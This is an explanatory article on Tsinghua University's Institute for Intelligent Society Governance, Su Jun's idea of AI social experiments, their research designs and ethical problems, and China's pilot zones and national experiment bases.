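# Tsinghua University's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance and its AI social experiments

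## What is the institute, and how did it come about?

The Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (清华大学智能社会治理研究院) is a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that studies how artificial intelligence changes people, organisations and society. Su Jun, a public policy scholar, leads it. Its main proposal is the AI social experiment, a long-running field study in which researchers observe or introduce an AI application in a real setting and measure its effects. Chinese ministries took up the idea and in 2021 named 92 places and institutions to run such experiments.

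The institute studies the social effects and governance of AI, including whether recommendation algorithms narrow what people see, what becomes of work when platforms replace employers, and how a city should use and restrain AI. This is separate from alignment, the technical work of getting AI models to pursue the aims their makers intend. Most of the published record comes from the institute itself, the university, a corporate partner and Chinese officials, and outsiders have confirmed only parts of it.

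### From an appeal to an institute

Su Jun came to AI from science and energy policy. Tsinghua University's *Su Jun* (2020), a staff profile, lists a doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the directorship of the university's Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy. A fuller profile, Tsinghua University's *SU Jun*, adds that he spent time at Harvard's Belfer Center under the policy scholar Lewis Branscomb, was the Chinese chair of a Harvard–Tsinghua workshop series on low-carbon development, and wrote a science policy textbook that many Chinese universities use. Neither profile lists AI among his research fields.

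That background still shows in how Su Jun describes innovation. At a United Nations event in June 2025, he divided it into basic research, generic technology development, demonstration and deployment, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). In this account, AI is a technology that a country tries out in real places and then spreads, and the scholar's job is to observe its effects during that process.

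In spring 2019, Su Jun and nine other scholars issued a public appeal to "carry out AI social experiments" and explore a Chinese path for governing an intelligent society, according to *智能社会研究* ("Research on the Intelligent Society"), a book by Su's team. Wang Qinmin, a former vice chair of China's top political advisory body, later said that the signatories came from Tsinghua and other institutions and that their academic proposal had gradually become national policy. 肖 (2026) reported his remarks for the news site Guangming Online in *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理*.

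Officials were using the same language within months. In October 2019, Li Meng, then vice minister of science and technology, told a Beijing AI conference that the ministry's AI pilot zones would run social experiments alongside technology demonstrations and policy trials, according to 环球网's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). By August 2020, Su Jun was leading the overall expert group for the national experiments, according to Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* (2020).

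Tsinghua created the institute in 2019, though the date is not certain. Su Jun's team gives that year in *智能社会研究*, and so did Guo Yong, vice chair of the University Council, at the 2025 UN event. ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)* gives 2021 without citing a source. There is some weak evidence for a later date. The May 2020 profile of Su Jun lists several directorships but not this one, and the university's undated news item on the launch ceremony appears above a copyright line that ends in 2021. But the profile may have been out of date, and the copyright line may date the website rather than the ceremony. Perhaps the university approved the institute in 2019 and held the ceremony later, but that is a guess. The 2019 date is more credible because it comes from the people who ran the founding, even if they have some interest in an early date.

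At the ceremony Xiang Botao, then deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, said that the institute would promote experiments and systematic study of the "new mechanisms, models and challenges" of an intelligent society. Xiang expected the work to help China modernise its system of government and take a global lead on such questions, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance*. The institute's academic advisory committee has two chairs: Gu Binglin, a former president of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

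### What "intelligent society" means

Su Jun uses "intelligent society" for the form of society that follows industrial and information society. *智能社会研究* defines it as one in which intelligent technologies (informational, physical and biological) are widely used, "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" intelligence develop side by side, and society as a whole becomes highly intelligent.

The book describes the intelligent society as the last of three stages. Digitisation came first, when sensors and databases turned processes into data and made single tasks more efficient. Networks then joined the separate systems and let them work together. In an intelligent society, algorithms and large models use those data and connections to analyse and decide on their own. The new name is meant to mark this last stage.

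The institute studies "governance" in two senses. One is using AI to govern, as when a city runs its traffic or services through a "city brain". The other is setting rules for AI and the firms that supply it. The institute therefore evaluates tools that the state wants to use and also looks for the harm they do.

According to the book, the 2019 appeal was the first formal use of the concept. But a footnote in the book acknowledges that the State Council, China's cabinet, had listed "building an intelligent society" among the tasks of its 2017 AI plan, and that Japan's government had proposed a "super-smart society" in January 2016. The book distinguishes these earlier texts on the grounds that they mostly meant using intelligent technology as a tool of social management. That distinction may be fair, but it only supports crediting Su Jun with a theory of the intelligent society, since the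 phrase was already in use.

Five features make up the core of the theory:

- **Abundant information.** Collecting, storing and spreading information becomes cheap, and people have more of it than they can handle. Recommendation algorithms help to produce "information cocoons", a narrowing of the range of content a person sees, while false material and AI errors spread.
- **Instant feedback.** Quick rewards stimulate the brain's reward circuits, and fragments of experience crowd out sustained thought. Social ties drift from stable, contract-like relations towards looser ones that people keep up for immediate satisfaction.
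- **Reshaped cognition.** AI-made works strain copyright law, rules that fit physical space fail online, and people's values and picture of the world shift in response.
- **Dissolving organisations.** Platform companies create large numbers of flexible jobs. The traditional Chinese work unit, which once tied people into society and regulated their conduct, loses its hold. Workers gain freedom and lose social protection.
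- **Newly powerful margins.** Scattered groups with little influence offline can find one another online and mobilise, which upsets an order that elites used to dominate.

Much of this would describe the internet of 2015 fairly well. Flexible platform work, online mobilisation and recommendation feeds all came before generative AI, so the five features do not by themselves show that a new form of society has begun. The argument about knowledge and trust is a stronger case for a break. In this account, people used to have a monopoly on making knowledge, but now a model produces text that looks like knowledge, others have to find a way to check it, and the model may acquire an authority that nobody gave it. The source cited for the five features is a 2025 article by Su Jun and Wei Yuming. The features are best read as hypotheses, which is how a programme of experiments would have to treat them.

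In October 2026 Su Jun set out ten problems for the field, which 肖 lists: information cocoons, group polarisation, manipulation of public opinion, platform power, energy demand, internet addiction, "knowledge chaos", changes in employment, long-tail power and machine minds. Most follow from the five features. Addiction, for example, is tied to instant feedback, and long-tail power is the influence that scattered groups gain once the network connects them. Energy demand and machine minds are harder to trace to those features, and have more to do with AI itself than with online life.

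The list does not include loss of human control over AI as a separate problem, nor does it include the use of AI to make weapons. The book by Su Jun's team does open with the possibility that AI raises the risk of nuclear war, and the team expects that trained AI agents may gain considerable autonomy and even become strong enough to compete with people. They conclude, as social scientists, that society may have to redefine the standing, rights and duties of its different members, including machines. They do not ask how to test or constrain a particular model.

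### Its place among Tsinghua's other AI bodies

Tsinghua has several centres with similar names and some of the same people. Su Jun's team describes the institute as a university-wide platform, and Tsinghua University's list of centres attached to the School of Public Policy and Management does not include it, but the school supplies much of its staff. Su Jun is a professor there and chairs the school's academic committee. Hao Sun, who works on technology addiction and the sociology of gaming, is an assistant professor at the school and a research fellow at the institute, and also directs research at the university's national experiment base for education, according to Tsinghua University's staff page. The Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy, which does belong to the school, marked its twentieth anniversary in 2026 and co-organises the institute's main events. The institute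 looks more like a new name for an established group of science-policy scholars than a new department.

The funding is harder to trace. In 2023 Tsinghua and Range (润泽), a data centre company, set up a joint research institute on intelligent society, with Su Jun as president. It is part of the School of Public Policy and Management and has a team of more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students from fields that include automation and computer science, according to Tsinghua University's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024). Its stated aims include studying social effects and speeding up the development and responsible deployment of general AI in China.

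Range has a commercial stake in the subject. Zhou Chaonan, who chairs the company and the joint institute's management committee, told the 2025 UN event that Range supplies computing power to the AI industry and is one of China's largest private data centre operators. According to the brokerage report *园区级 IDC 领军企业，数据经济时代显著受益* (2024), telecom carriers were the direct customers for over 90 percent of Range's revenue in 2021, and the end users behind them included ByteDance's news app Toutiao, the video platform Kuaishou, the delivery company Meituan and government ministries. Range therefore earns money from computing for Toutiao and Kuaishou, which run on recommendation algorithms, while it is a partner in research on information cocoons.

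Only part of what Range pays for is public. Zhou has co-written books with Su Jun under the partnership. In 2025, according to Digital Watch's transcript, Zhou announced a fund at Tsinghua to reward teachers and students who contribute to the field, without naming a sum. In October 2026 Zhou promised further support for the institute's forum and training workshop, and a joint social experiment on AI agents that serve people. These ties are a reason to make the contracts and budgets public, especially for studies of the platforms that use Range's data centres, though they are not evidence that Range has influenced a result.

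Other people at Tsinghua mainly handle international governance and the most severe risks. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who advises the State Council, directs the Institute for AI International Governance, according to Schwarzman College's *薛 澜* (2022). That institute publishes reports on AI governance and holds a yearly international forum, which it held at the University of Melbourne in 2025, according to its Tsinghua University website. In 2026 it became host to a United Nations University hub on ethical and responsible AI, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026).

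Xue Lan and Andrew Yao are also central to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that its founders present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and that the university's experts are prominent among its members who have publicly worried about catastrophic risk. They name Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as the third key figure. As of June 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, although some member organisations did.

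The two groups overlap. Su Jun is an academic member of Xue Lan's institute and has served as deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, which Xue Lan directs. Yao co-chairs the advisory committee of Su Jun's institute and, according to *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021), was chair of Xue Lan's in 2021. The division of labour is still fairly clear. Xue Lan, Yao and Fu Ying are the first people to consult on how Chinese experts think about an AI system escaping human control, while Su Jun's group studies what AI does to a school or a neighbourhood.

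### Teaching, forums and the United Nations

The institute offers a course on intelligent society governance to all graduate students at Tsinghua and has begun to bring the subject to other universities. On 17 October 2026 it held its fifth forum on intelligent society development and governance, along with a workshop to train researchers in social experiments. The science and education policy centre and the Range joint institute were co-organisers. At the opening, representatives of more than 30 institutions launched a "virtual teaching and research office" under the Ministry of Education, a network in which the institutions are to develop teaching in the field together.

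The guest list is some evidence of the institute's standing. Every speaker whom 肖 names was a current or former official, a member of Tsinghua or an industry executive. Li Meng, who was a vice minister in 2019, returned to argue that AI is changing from a tool into something that carries out tasks by itself. Wang Guoping, a former party secretary of Hangzhou, called the tension between equal access to AI and an "AI divide" the central contradiction of an intelligent society. Both arguments are substantial, but 肖's report includes no critic of the programme among the speakers.

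Abroad, the institute has used the UN's Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society, as a platform. According to *智能社会研究*, the United Nations set up events on the intelligent society for four years running from 2022 and invited Su Jun's team to organise them. The forum's own records suggest a more ordinary arrangement, in which the UN provided a venue but not an endorsement. A bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, organised the 2022 online session and the institute co-hosted it, according to the Internet Governance Forum. An application for the following year, Internet Governance Forum's *Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism* (2023), proposes comparing how different countries try out and revise AI policies.

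The 2022 session was more international in substance. Its speakers included John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner at Cornell, and Simon Marvin, who studies cities at Sheffield and Sydney. Su Jun presented the ideal of a "humanistic intelligent society" that balances technical efficiency and human values. The panel called for a global academic alliance, an international fund and a shared platform for data from AI social experiments.

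The events of 2024 and 2025 launched the books written with Range. The 2025 session lasted half an hour and had two invited commentators. One was the principal of Tsinghua's primary school, who also co-directs the university's experiment base. The other, Ahmed Elsabbagh, an engineering professor at Ain Shams University in Cairo, talked mostly about Egypt, where students use AI to cheat and fewer than a fifth of public universities had updated their academic rules.

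## What is an AI social experiment, and is it sound?

AI social experiments are the long-running field studies at the centre of the institute's work. Su Jun and Huang Cui, a public administration scholar at Zhejiang University, argued for them in the newspaper Guangming Daily in December 2019. Their article, *探索人工智能社会治理的中国方案* ("Exploring a Chinese approach to the social governance of AI"), is short and written for general readers, but it already contains most of the later argument.

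### Why measure early

The argument starts with AI's ability to take over some thinking and deciding, as well as the physical and repetitive work that earlier machines took over. Su Jun and Huang mention two fears about this. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk worried that machines would escape human control, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee worried more that jobs would disappear and money would collect in a few hands. Researchers can learn a good deal about jobs from a field study but very little about loss of control, so the method mainly addresses Lee's concerns.

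Su Jun then argues that nobody can work out these effects from theory alone, because the risks change with the technology and new problems lead to new kinds of organisation that no one had planned for. Governments therefore need evidence from real settings on how firms reorganise around large models, or how people's opinions polarise. He developed the point in *Evidence-Based Research on Intelligent Society Governance by Social Experiments* (2022), which his team's book *智能社会研究* draws on. The book also proposes combining experiments with sensors, merged databases and computer modelling so that officials can follow risks in real time. That would involve collecting far more personal data than a study of a few clinics.

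In 2019 Su Jun and Huang thought that AI was only beginning to spread and that no "lock-in" had occurred. Lock-in means that firms, officials and users have built so much around a technology that it is very hard to change course. Before that point, researchers can start small, find any harm while few people are exposed to it, and pass the results back to engineers and regulators. The results could change how firms handle data, who is responsible for an algorithm, or which technical approach developers choose.

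The two authors want these studies to be long-term, wide in scope and multidisciplinary. Some effects, such as a change in how children make friends, take years to appear. A result from one school or industry may not hold in another. An engineer, a psychologist and a sociologist will look for different kinds of harm in the same classroom.

The demand for long studies conflicts with the argument from timing. If the window before lock-in is short, a ten-year study will report after it has closed. By August 2026, Xu Lei (2026) described AI in *实验主义治理* ("Experimentalist governance") as already deeply embedded in every sector. Xu, who works on the ethics of technology at Nanjing Agricultural University, also warns that results can become outdated when the technology is updated. If a supplier replaces a classroom tool every year, a five-year study of it measures five different tools. The strongest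 part of the argument is the case for early records, because nobody can go back later and measure how a school worked before AI arrived.

### Dewey, Hawthorne and experimentalist governance

Su Jun's team traces social experiments to the pragmatism of John Dewey, the American philosopher, who judged ideas by what happens when people act on them. Su Jun and Huang reviewed the theory and methods in a 2023 book, *社会实验理论与方法评介* ("Social Experiments: A Review of Theory and Methods"). In *智能社会研究*, the team says the method's strengths are sound conclusions about cause and effect and lessons from real social situations.

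Su Jun and Huang take as their historical model the Hawthorne studies, which began in the 1920s at a Western Electric factory near Chicago and examined how lighting, rest breaks and other conditions affected workers. They present the studies as the way an earlier generation came to understand industrial society. The precedent is slightly awkward, as the studies are now best known for the "Hawthorne effect", the suspicion that workers changed their behaviour because researchers were watching them. The same effect could distort any study of AI in a workplace.

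Su Jun derives a theory of government from the same roots. Experimentalist governance means making policy by trying measures locally, reviewing the results and adjusting, instead of fixing rules in advance. Xu takes the standard account from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In that account, a central body sets broad goals and ways of measuring progress, local bodies pursue the goals in their own way, everyone compares results, and the central body revises the goals before the cycle repeats. Xu adds a reason for governing this way from the theory of complex systems. When many people and organisations react to one another, the outcome is more than the sum of their separate plans, and a planner cannot calculate it beforehand.

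A social experiment supplies evidence and experimentalist governance is a way of using it, but either can exist without the other. In December 2025, for example, China's industry ministry allowed two car models with conditional self-driving onto designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing, under speed limits. Xu counts this as experimentalist governance because the data will inform later rules. The trial need not involve a comparison with similar roads without such cars.

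Su Jun's own version is more sweeping. In *智能社会研究*, his team expects bureaucratic hierarchies and "command and control" policies to stop working, and has little faith in declarations drawn up by experts. The team says the only feasible way through the uncertainty is for ordinary people everywhere to find the boundary between human and machine intelligence by acting, reviewing the results and adjusting. The book does little to establish this, and the Chinese programme itself relies on bureaucratic hierarchy, since ministries choose the sites.

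Xu is more candid about what can go wrong. Firms may hide risks to launch sooner, officials may not understand the technology they supervise, and small companies and members of the public may lack the means to take part. Some participants may alter or select data to get the conclusion they want. All of these would spoil the feedback the theory depends on, and repeating the experiments would not help if each round used bad data.

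### How a study runs

An official guideline of April 2025, *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), gives the fullest protocol. It has three stages.

To prepare, the organisers choose a technology and either select an existing setting or build one. They bring together one body to supply the technology, one to use it and one to study it. These partners jointly write a plan covering the site, money, data and ethical risks.

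In the measurement stage, researchers turn a broad concern, such as effects on behaviour, into something they can count, such as the means of transport people choose. They then draw a sample, set up an experimental group and a control group (people or places without the AI application), and collect data through observation, questionnaires and digital records.

In the feedback stage, the partners turn the findings into technical standards or policy advice and evaluate how well the experiment went.

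The guideline also spells out the three levels at which Su Jun's team wants to measure effects:

| Level | Example of AI use | Possible effect | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Facial recognition | A changed sense of security | Survey answers on risk and wellbeing; how often people use an app |
| Organisation | Smart manufacturing | Reorganised management | Productivity, quality, speed of response |
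| Society | Digital government | Changed public services | Speed of government response; satisfaction; how evenly services reach people |

This is a sensible outline, and the instruction to use a control group matters. But the supplier helps design the test of its own product. The protocol also does not require researchers to register their hypotheses before they see the data, or to publish results that show no effect. Both are common protections against reporting only favourable results, and they matter here because the programme counts standards and policy advice among its achievements.

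### Three designs under one name

Many of these studies have less control than the name "experiment" suggests. In the strict sense, a field experiment is a randomised trial in a realistic setting, as Wu Jueyu and Dai Hengchen (2024) define it in the textbook chapter *田野实验* ("Field experiments"). Researchers decide by lot who gets the AI application. Wang Siqi (2018) explains in *公共管理与政策研究中的实地实验* ("Field experiments in public management and policy research") that this balances, on average, all the differences between the groups that might affect the result, even those the researchers haven't identified. Other designs have to identify and adjust for each of these differences.

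Su Jun and Huang's 2019 definition is looser. They refer to social, political or technological changes that create conditions close to an ideal experiment. That describes a natural experiment, in which the researcher compares places a change reached with places it did not, without deciding which places it reaches.

Chu Erming and Tang Xiya (2022) used this design in *智慧城市建设提升市域社会治理能力机制研究*, though not for Su Jun's institute. They followed 208 Chinese cities from 2005 to 2020 and compared those in the national smart-city pilot with the rest. They estimated that joining the pilot raised a city's capacity for social governance by 102 percent on average, on an index they had built, with larger gains in big, prosperous and open cities. It is hard to believe that technology alone doubled this capacity. Cities do not join the pilot at random, and a government that is improving quickly for other reasons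 may also be more likely to get in.

Many other studies called AI social experiments are observational. In *人工智能伦理治理的实验方法论探究* (2024), an article on experimental methods in AI ethics, Yu Xue describes social experiments as using surveys and interviews in real settings, as opposed to computer simulations. In *教育社会实验* ("Social experiments in education", 2022), Tong Lili acknowledges that scholars have not agreed on a definition, and counts China's move to remote teaching in 2020 as a social experiment. The move involved some 280 million pupils and left no comparable group in ordinary lessons.

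Tong's own example uses the word even more loosely. Its stated aim was to find out whether educational apps lighten pupils' workload and make learning more efficient. Over three months, testers examined 100 apps, with user trials at one school in Guangzhou and another in Xiong'an. They scored the apps on logic, performance under load and interface. This is useful software testing, but it does not measure pupils' workload.

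Observation can still turn up a harm that no one had thought to test for, and a good interview may explain why a tool failed. But observation alone cannot show how much of a change the AI caused. For example, Xu cites a system in Hangzhou's Yuhang district that cut the average time for handling local incidents by more than 30 percent, but gives no figures for districts without the system.

### A worked example

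Here is an invented case. Some clinics adopt an AI system for booking patients, and their average waiting time falls from 60 to 40 minutes. A report on those clinics alone would credit the system with 20 minutes. But in similar clinics without AI, waiting times fall from 60 to 50 minutes over the same period, perhaps because the flu season ended. The estimate subtracts this general improvement:

(60 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 20 − 10 = 10 minutes.

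Statisticians call this a difference in differences. In the terms of *Social Science Experiments*, a textbook by the political scientist Donald Green, each clinic has two potential outcomes, its waiting time with the system and its waiting time without it. The treatment effect is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only one of the two at each AI clinic, so they use the clinics without AI to estimate the other. The figure of 10 minutes is right only if waiting times at the AI clinics would also have fallen by 10 minutes without AI.

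Now suppose that the AI clinics volunteered, and that their managers were keen to improve and had already hired more nurses. The extra nurses and the general improvement of 10 minutes would have cut waiting times to 43 minutes even without the system. The system then saved only 3 minutes, and the other 7 minutes attributed to it came from the extra nurses. Comparing starting waiting times would not reveal this, because both groups started at 60 minutes. If the researchers had randomly assigned a large number of clinics, both groups would have included keen managers.

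A lottery does not prevent bias if patients switch clinics. Suppose people hear that the AI clinics are quicker and switch to them, which adds 4 minutes to the wait there and takes 4 minutes off the wait elsewhere. Without the switching, the average waits would have been 36 and 54 minutes, and the estimated effect would have been 18 minutes instead of 10. If the AI clinics instead send complicated cases to their neighbours, the neighbours slow down and the study overestimates the system's benefit. Researchers can limit these problems by assigning whole towns that are far apart, but then they have fewer units to compare and chance affects the results more.

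The example also shows why Su Jun's three levels are useful. A clinic may shorten its queue while patients across the town wait just as long, or while doctors spend less time with each patient. But control groups are harder to find at the larger levels. Researchers can compare one clinic with many others, but a study of the whole Chinese labour market has no equivalent market to use as a control.

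### The ethical objections

Yu Xue and Li Lun (2023), in *人工智能社会实验的伦理关切* ("Ethical concerns on social experiments of AI"), start from what they call the "second-order" character of these studies. A society runs them partly to solve the ethical problems of AI, yet the studies create ethical problems of their own. Nobody can be sure in advance what those problems will be, because the experiments are run to find out effects that are still unknown.

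The two philosophers, at Dalian University of Technology, single out privacy, deception and "dirty hands" as problems. Privacy is a concern because the researchers record how people behave around a machine, often for a long time. Deception is tempting because people who know exactly what a study is looking for may behave differently (the Hawthorne effect), which gives researchers a scientific reason to tell them less. "Dirty hands" is a term from political philosophy for doing something wrong to bring about a greater good. An experimenter does this by exposing one neighbourhood to a system that may be harmful so that the rest of the country can avoid the harm.

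Yu and Li do not want the experiments to stop. They propose four principles from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. These fit a trial of a tutoring app quite well, because a family can decline to use it, but they are a bad fit for a city-wide system. A resident who objects to an AI traffic scheme would have to stop using the roads to avoid it, and having a control group would not give that resident another way to opt out.

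In *智能社会实验* ("Intelligent society experiments"), Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024) take up the separate question of who is responsible for the harm, and distinguish four "responsibility gaps". Li works at Tsinghua, so some of this criticism comes from Su Jun's university. If, for example, an AI triage system in a trial sends a seriously ill patient home, it may be unfair to blame anyone, because the engineers, the hospital and the researchers each made a reasonable decision (a gap in culpability). The doctor may be unable to explain the decision to the patient (moral accountability), and the health authority may be unable to explain it to the public (public accountability). Perhaps no one saw it as their job to prevent the mistake (active responsibility).

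Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand a system and be able to direct it well enough to be accountable for it. This is a good standard for deciding whether a trial should begin. It is less useful once the trial is running, because the more closely a doctor checks each decision, the less the trial shows about how the system performs in ordinary use.

Supporters usually answer the critics by proposing safeguards. Su Jun and Huang want to start small, so that a mistake affects few people. Tong adds that participants should be informed and that an independent third party should organise the experiment. Tong's own design makes that independence difficult, because the technology companies supply the underlying data and the measurement algorithms.

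Xu proposes the most detailed list of protections for participants. Organisers would explain the experiment in plain language and obtain voluntary consent, which for high-risk projects would have to be written or separate. Participants could leave at any time without giving a reason, and could check whether the organisers were following the plan. Outside assessors would review how well the experiment had protected people's rights. Xu proposes this partly because, in Xu's account, organisers often simplify the risk warning and cut short the time for consent.

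Xu also wants to exempt firms from some liability to encourage them to take part. In a technical test, a firm that kept to its registered plan would not be liable for unexpected faults. In a wider rollout, the exemption would cover only minor damage caused by the technology's known limits. A firm would have to file a risk assessment beforehand, carry out its safety measures, and report regularly to the government under third-party supervision. It would still be liable for serious consequences it caused deliberately or through gross negligence.

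The conditions are reasonable, but Xu does not say whether the exemption removes an injured participant's claim to compensation or only protects the firm from punishment. The proposal does provide for complaints, lawsuits and mediation. If the exemption removes the claim, people who were injured after agreeing to help with the research would have to bear their own losses. Xu does not propose a compensation fund or compulsory insurance, either of which would be a simple solution.

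### What the rules require

Chinese rules require some of these safeguards. The general measures on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), have been in force since 1 December 2023. They cover scientific and technological activities that test, survey or observe people, or that use personal data. The person in charge must apply to an ethics committee and submit a consent form. The committee checks how the researchers will recruit people, explain the risks, protect vulnerable groups and compensate for injuries. Anyone who goes ahead without the required approval can face penalties.

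The measures protect independence more weakly. A committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution, and applicants must declare their funding and conflicts of interest. But the measures do not require the organiser to be independent of the technology's supplier, and they impose no general duty to start small. Two committee members can review a project with minimal risk.

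In newer trial measures specific to AI, ten government departments told reviewers to consider human wellbeing, fairness and whether people can control and trust a system, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures took effect on 2 April 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). The draft published by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), focused more on the AI system than on the people in a study. Its list of application documents included the algorithms and data sources but no consent form. Ethics review still relies first on institutions reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

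*智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）*, the guideline written specifically for AI social experiments, is weaker than either set of measures. It calls for "necessary" ethics review and for fairness to vulnerable groups when researchers divide people into samples, but it is optional (organisations "may" consult it) and sets no penalties. This leaves uncertainty about government projects. A university team that surveys residents about a city's new AI system plainly falls under the 2023 measures. Those measures do not settle whether they also cover a city that installs the system, watches what happens and calls it an experiment, and the city could argue that it is carrying out ordinary administration.

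## How did the idea become national policy, and what do the experiment bases do?

China's Ministry of Science and Technology made AI social experiments part of national policy in August 2019, a few months after Su Jun and nine other scholars called for them. Its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) invited cities to become test areas for AI, with about 20 planned by 2023. Each zone had four tasks: demonstrating AI applications, trying out policies, running social experiments, and building infrastructure such as data centres.

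### The pilot zones

The ministry told the zones to "organize long-term and interdisciplinary social experiments" and to record how AI changed the behaviour of people and organisations, the structure of employment, and incomes.

The entry conditions had more to do with industry. A city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million), related industries worth more than 20 billion yuan, good data centres, AI research institutes and a dedicated AI fund. None of the conditions concerned the city's ability to measure social effects. The conditions also limit what the experiments can show, because a result from a rich city with many AI companies may not hold in a poor one.

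Applicants sent a plan to the ministry through their provincial government, and a panel of AI and policy experts reviewed it. Each zone then reported to the ministry every December. The ministry was to pick practices that worked and offer them as examples for the whole country. By March 2020, the ministry had approved 11 zones, according to the translators' introduction to the guidelines.

Thirteen months later, the Ministry of Science and Technology replaced this text with its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020). The new guidelines kept social experiments in the definition of a pilot zone and added the aim of finding new ways to build a 智能社会, which Su Jun's group translates as "intelligent society". They also gave more weight to solving problems in bringing AI to market.

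The wording of the experiment task probably changed as well. *智慧教育资讯* ("Smart Education Newsletter", 2022), from an education ministry research base at Beijing Normal University, prints a version that calls for long-term, interdisciplinary research on AI's effects on individuals, organisations and society. The newsletter attributes this version to the 2019 guidelines, but the extract lists the Chengdu–Chongqing region among the priorities and the 2019 text does not, so it most likely comes from the 2020 revision. If so, the revision removed the explicit mention of jobs and incomes and adopted the three levels that Su Jun's team uses.

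### The bases and the 2021 plan

In 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and seven other central bodies created a second, larger network of 92 national experiment bases, 10 comprehensive and 82 specialised in one field. The pilot zones are mainly cities, though counties with a strong AI industry could also apply. A base, by contrast, can be a partnership between a university and a local government office.

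In December 2021 the Communist Party's central commission for cybersecurity and informatisation put the experiments into a five-year plan. The 14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatisation calls for "social governance experiments under conditions of artificial intelligence" and lists six fields:

| Field | What the experiments should examine |
|---|---|
| Medicine | How well AI works in diagnosis, robotics, public health and drug research; its effects on medical staff and patients; privacy and ethics in disease control |
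| City management | Administrative efficiency, city operations, traffic, residents' satisfaction |
| Elder care | Older people's happiness, the quality of care, the work of carers |
| Environment | How to run and supervise environmental protection with AI; effects on privacy and data security |
| Education | Teaching methods, pupils, effects on society |
| Risk prevention | How to combine AI with satellites, video surveillance, sensors and emergency broadcasts to spot accidents and disasters early |

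A seventh item is a research platform that would gather data on every element of the "social system" and simulate that system on a very large scale. This is close to the real-time monitoring that Su Jun's team proposed.

Most of these are real research questions. Whether AI makes older people happier, for example, has no obvious answer, and a government that only wanted to promote the technology would have little reason to find out. But the risk prevention entry covers only how to make the system work, not how it affects the people under the cameras. The entries on medicine and the environment mention privacy, but the one on city management doesn't, although a "city brain" may follow people's movements all day. Employment comes up only through the work of carers, although fear of job losses was one of the original reasons for the experiments.

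### Two bases: Dalian and Pingding

The base in Dalian, a north-eastern port city, specialises in community governance, the running of urban neighbourhoods. Dalian University of Technology and the city's civil affairs bureau lead it together. According to the university's *State Experimental Base for Intelligent Society Governance*, the base dates from August 2021, eight ministries and commissions have approved it, and it has 88 staff, along with outside legal, financial and technical advisers.

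The base presents itself mainly as a think tank. It advises local authorities, trains students and holds seminars, and its research leans towards public security and emergency management. Its specialists include six people qualified in "social stability" assessment, an official check on whether a decision might cause unrest. The university credits the base with five completed research projects, 38 publications and 12 policy documents drafted for Party committees and governments. It dates this tally to May 2021, three months before the base existed, so either the date is wrong or the tally counts members' earlier work.

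Dalian University of Technology does not describe on the page any experiment with an AI application, a group of people who used it and a measured result, though some may exist elsewhere. Yu Xue and Li Lun, the philosophers who raised ethical objections to AI social experiments, work at the same university.

Pingding, a county in the northern province of Shanxi, opened its base for city management on 30 June 2022. China Daily's *Pingding founds national smart social governance experimental base* (2022) describes it as the only county-level base in China. The county planned to collect and share more data, link departments' systems, and digitise rural development, environmental protection, public safety and public services. It aimed to improve its digital infrastructure and strengthen its digital economy by 2025.

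Any county with a digital government project could have listed the same goals. China Daily mentions no question that the base was meant to answer and no comparison with a county that lacked the new systems. The article is a short local news item, so a research plan may have existed and gone unreported. But the goals Pingding announced were all about building things, and a county could meet all of them without learning how AI affects its residents.

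Neither account explains why the ministries chose that place. This makes the bases less transparent than the pilot zones, which have yearly reports and published entry conditions.

### What the institute does for the bases

Su Jun was leading the expert group for the national experiments in 2020, before the ministries named any bases. The institute's visible work since then has been teaching, advice and publicity. It runs its forum and training workshop and has published a textbook on governing an intelligent society, according to 肖. It also collects cases from the bases and presents them abroad.

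The institute shares this role with others. In education, the research base at Beijing Normal University compiled its newsletter, *智慧教育资讯*, partly to support the education bases. The newsletter reprinted Su Jun's case for AI social experiments alongside essays by scholars from other institutions. It also offered the bases older models to learn from, including Sweden's school reform of 1949–1962 and an American study of mathematics courses built on tutoring software. These are good choices because they show teachers and officials what a long study of a school system looks like.

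Tsinghua also has its own education base, so it takes part in the programme as well as advising it and publishing accounts of its success. An outside evaluator would be better placed to judge whether the bases are any good.

### The 2025 guidelines

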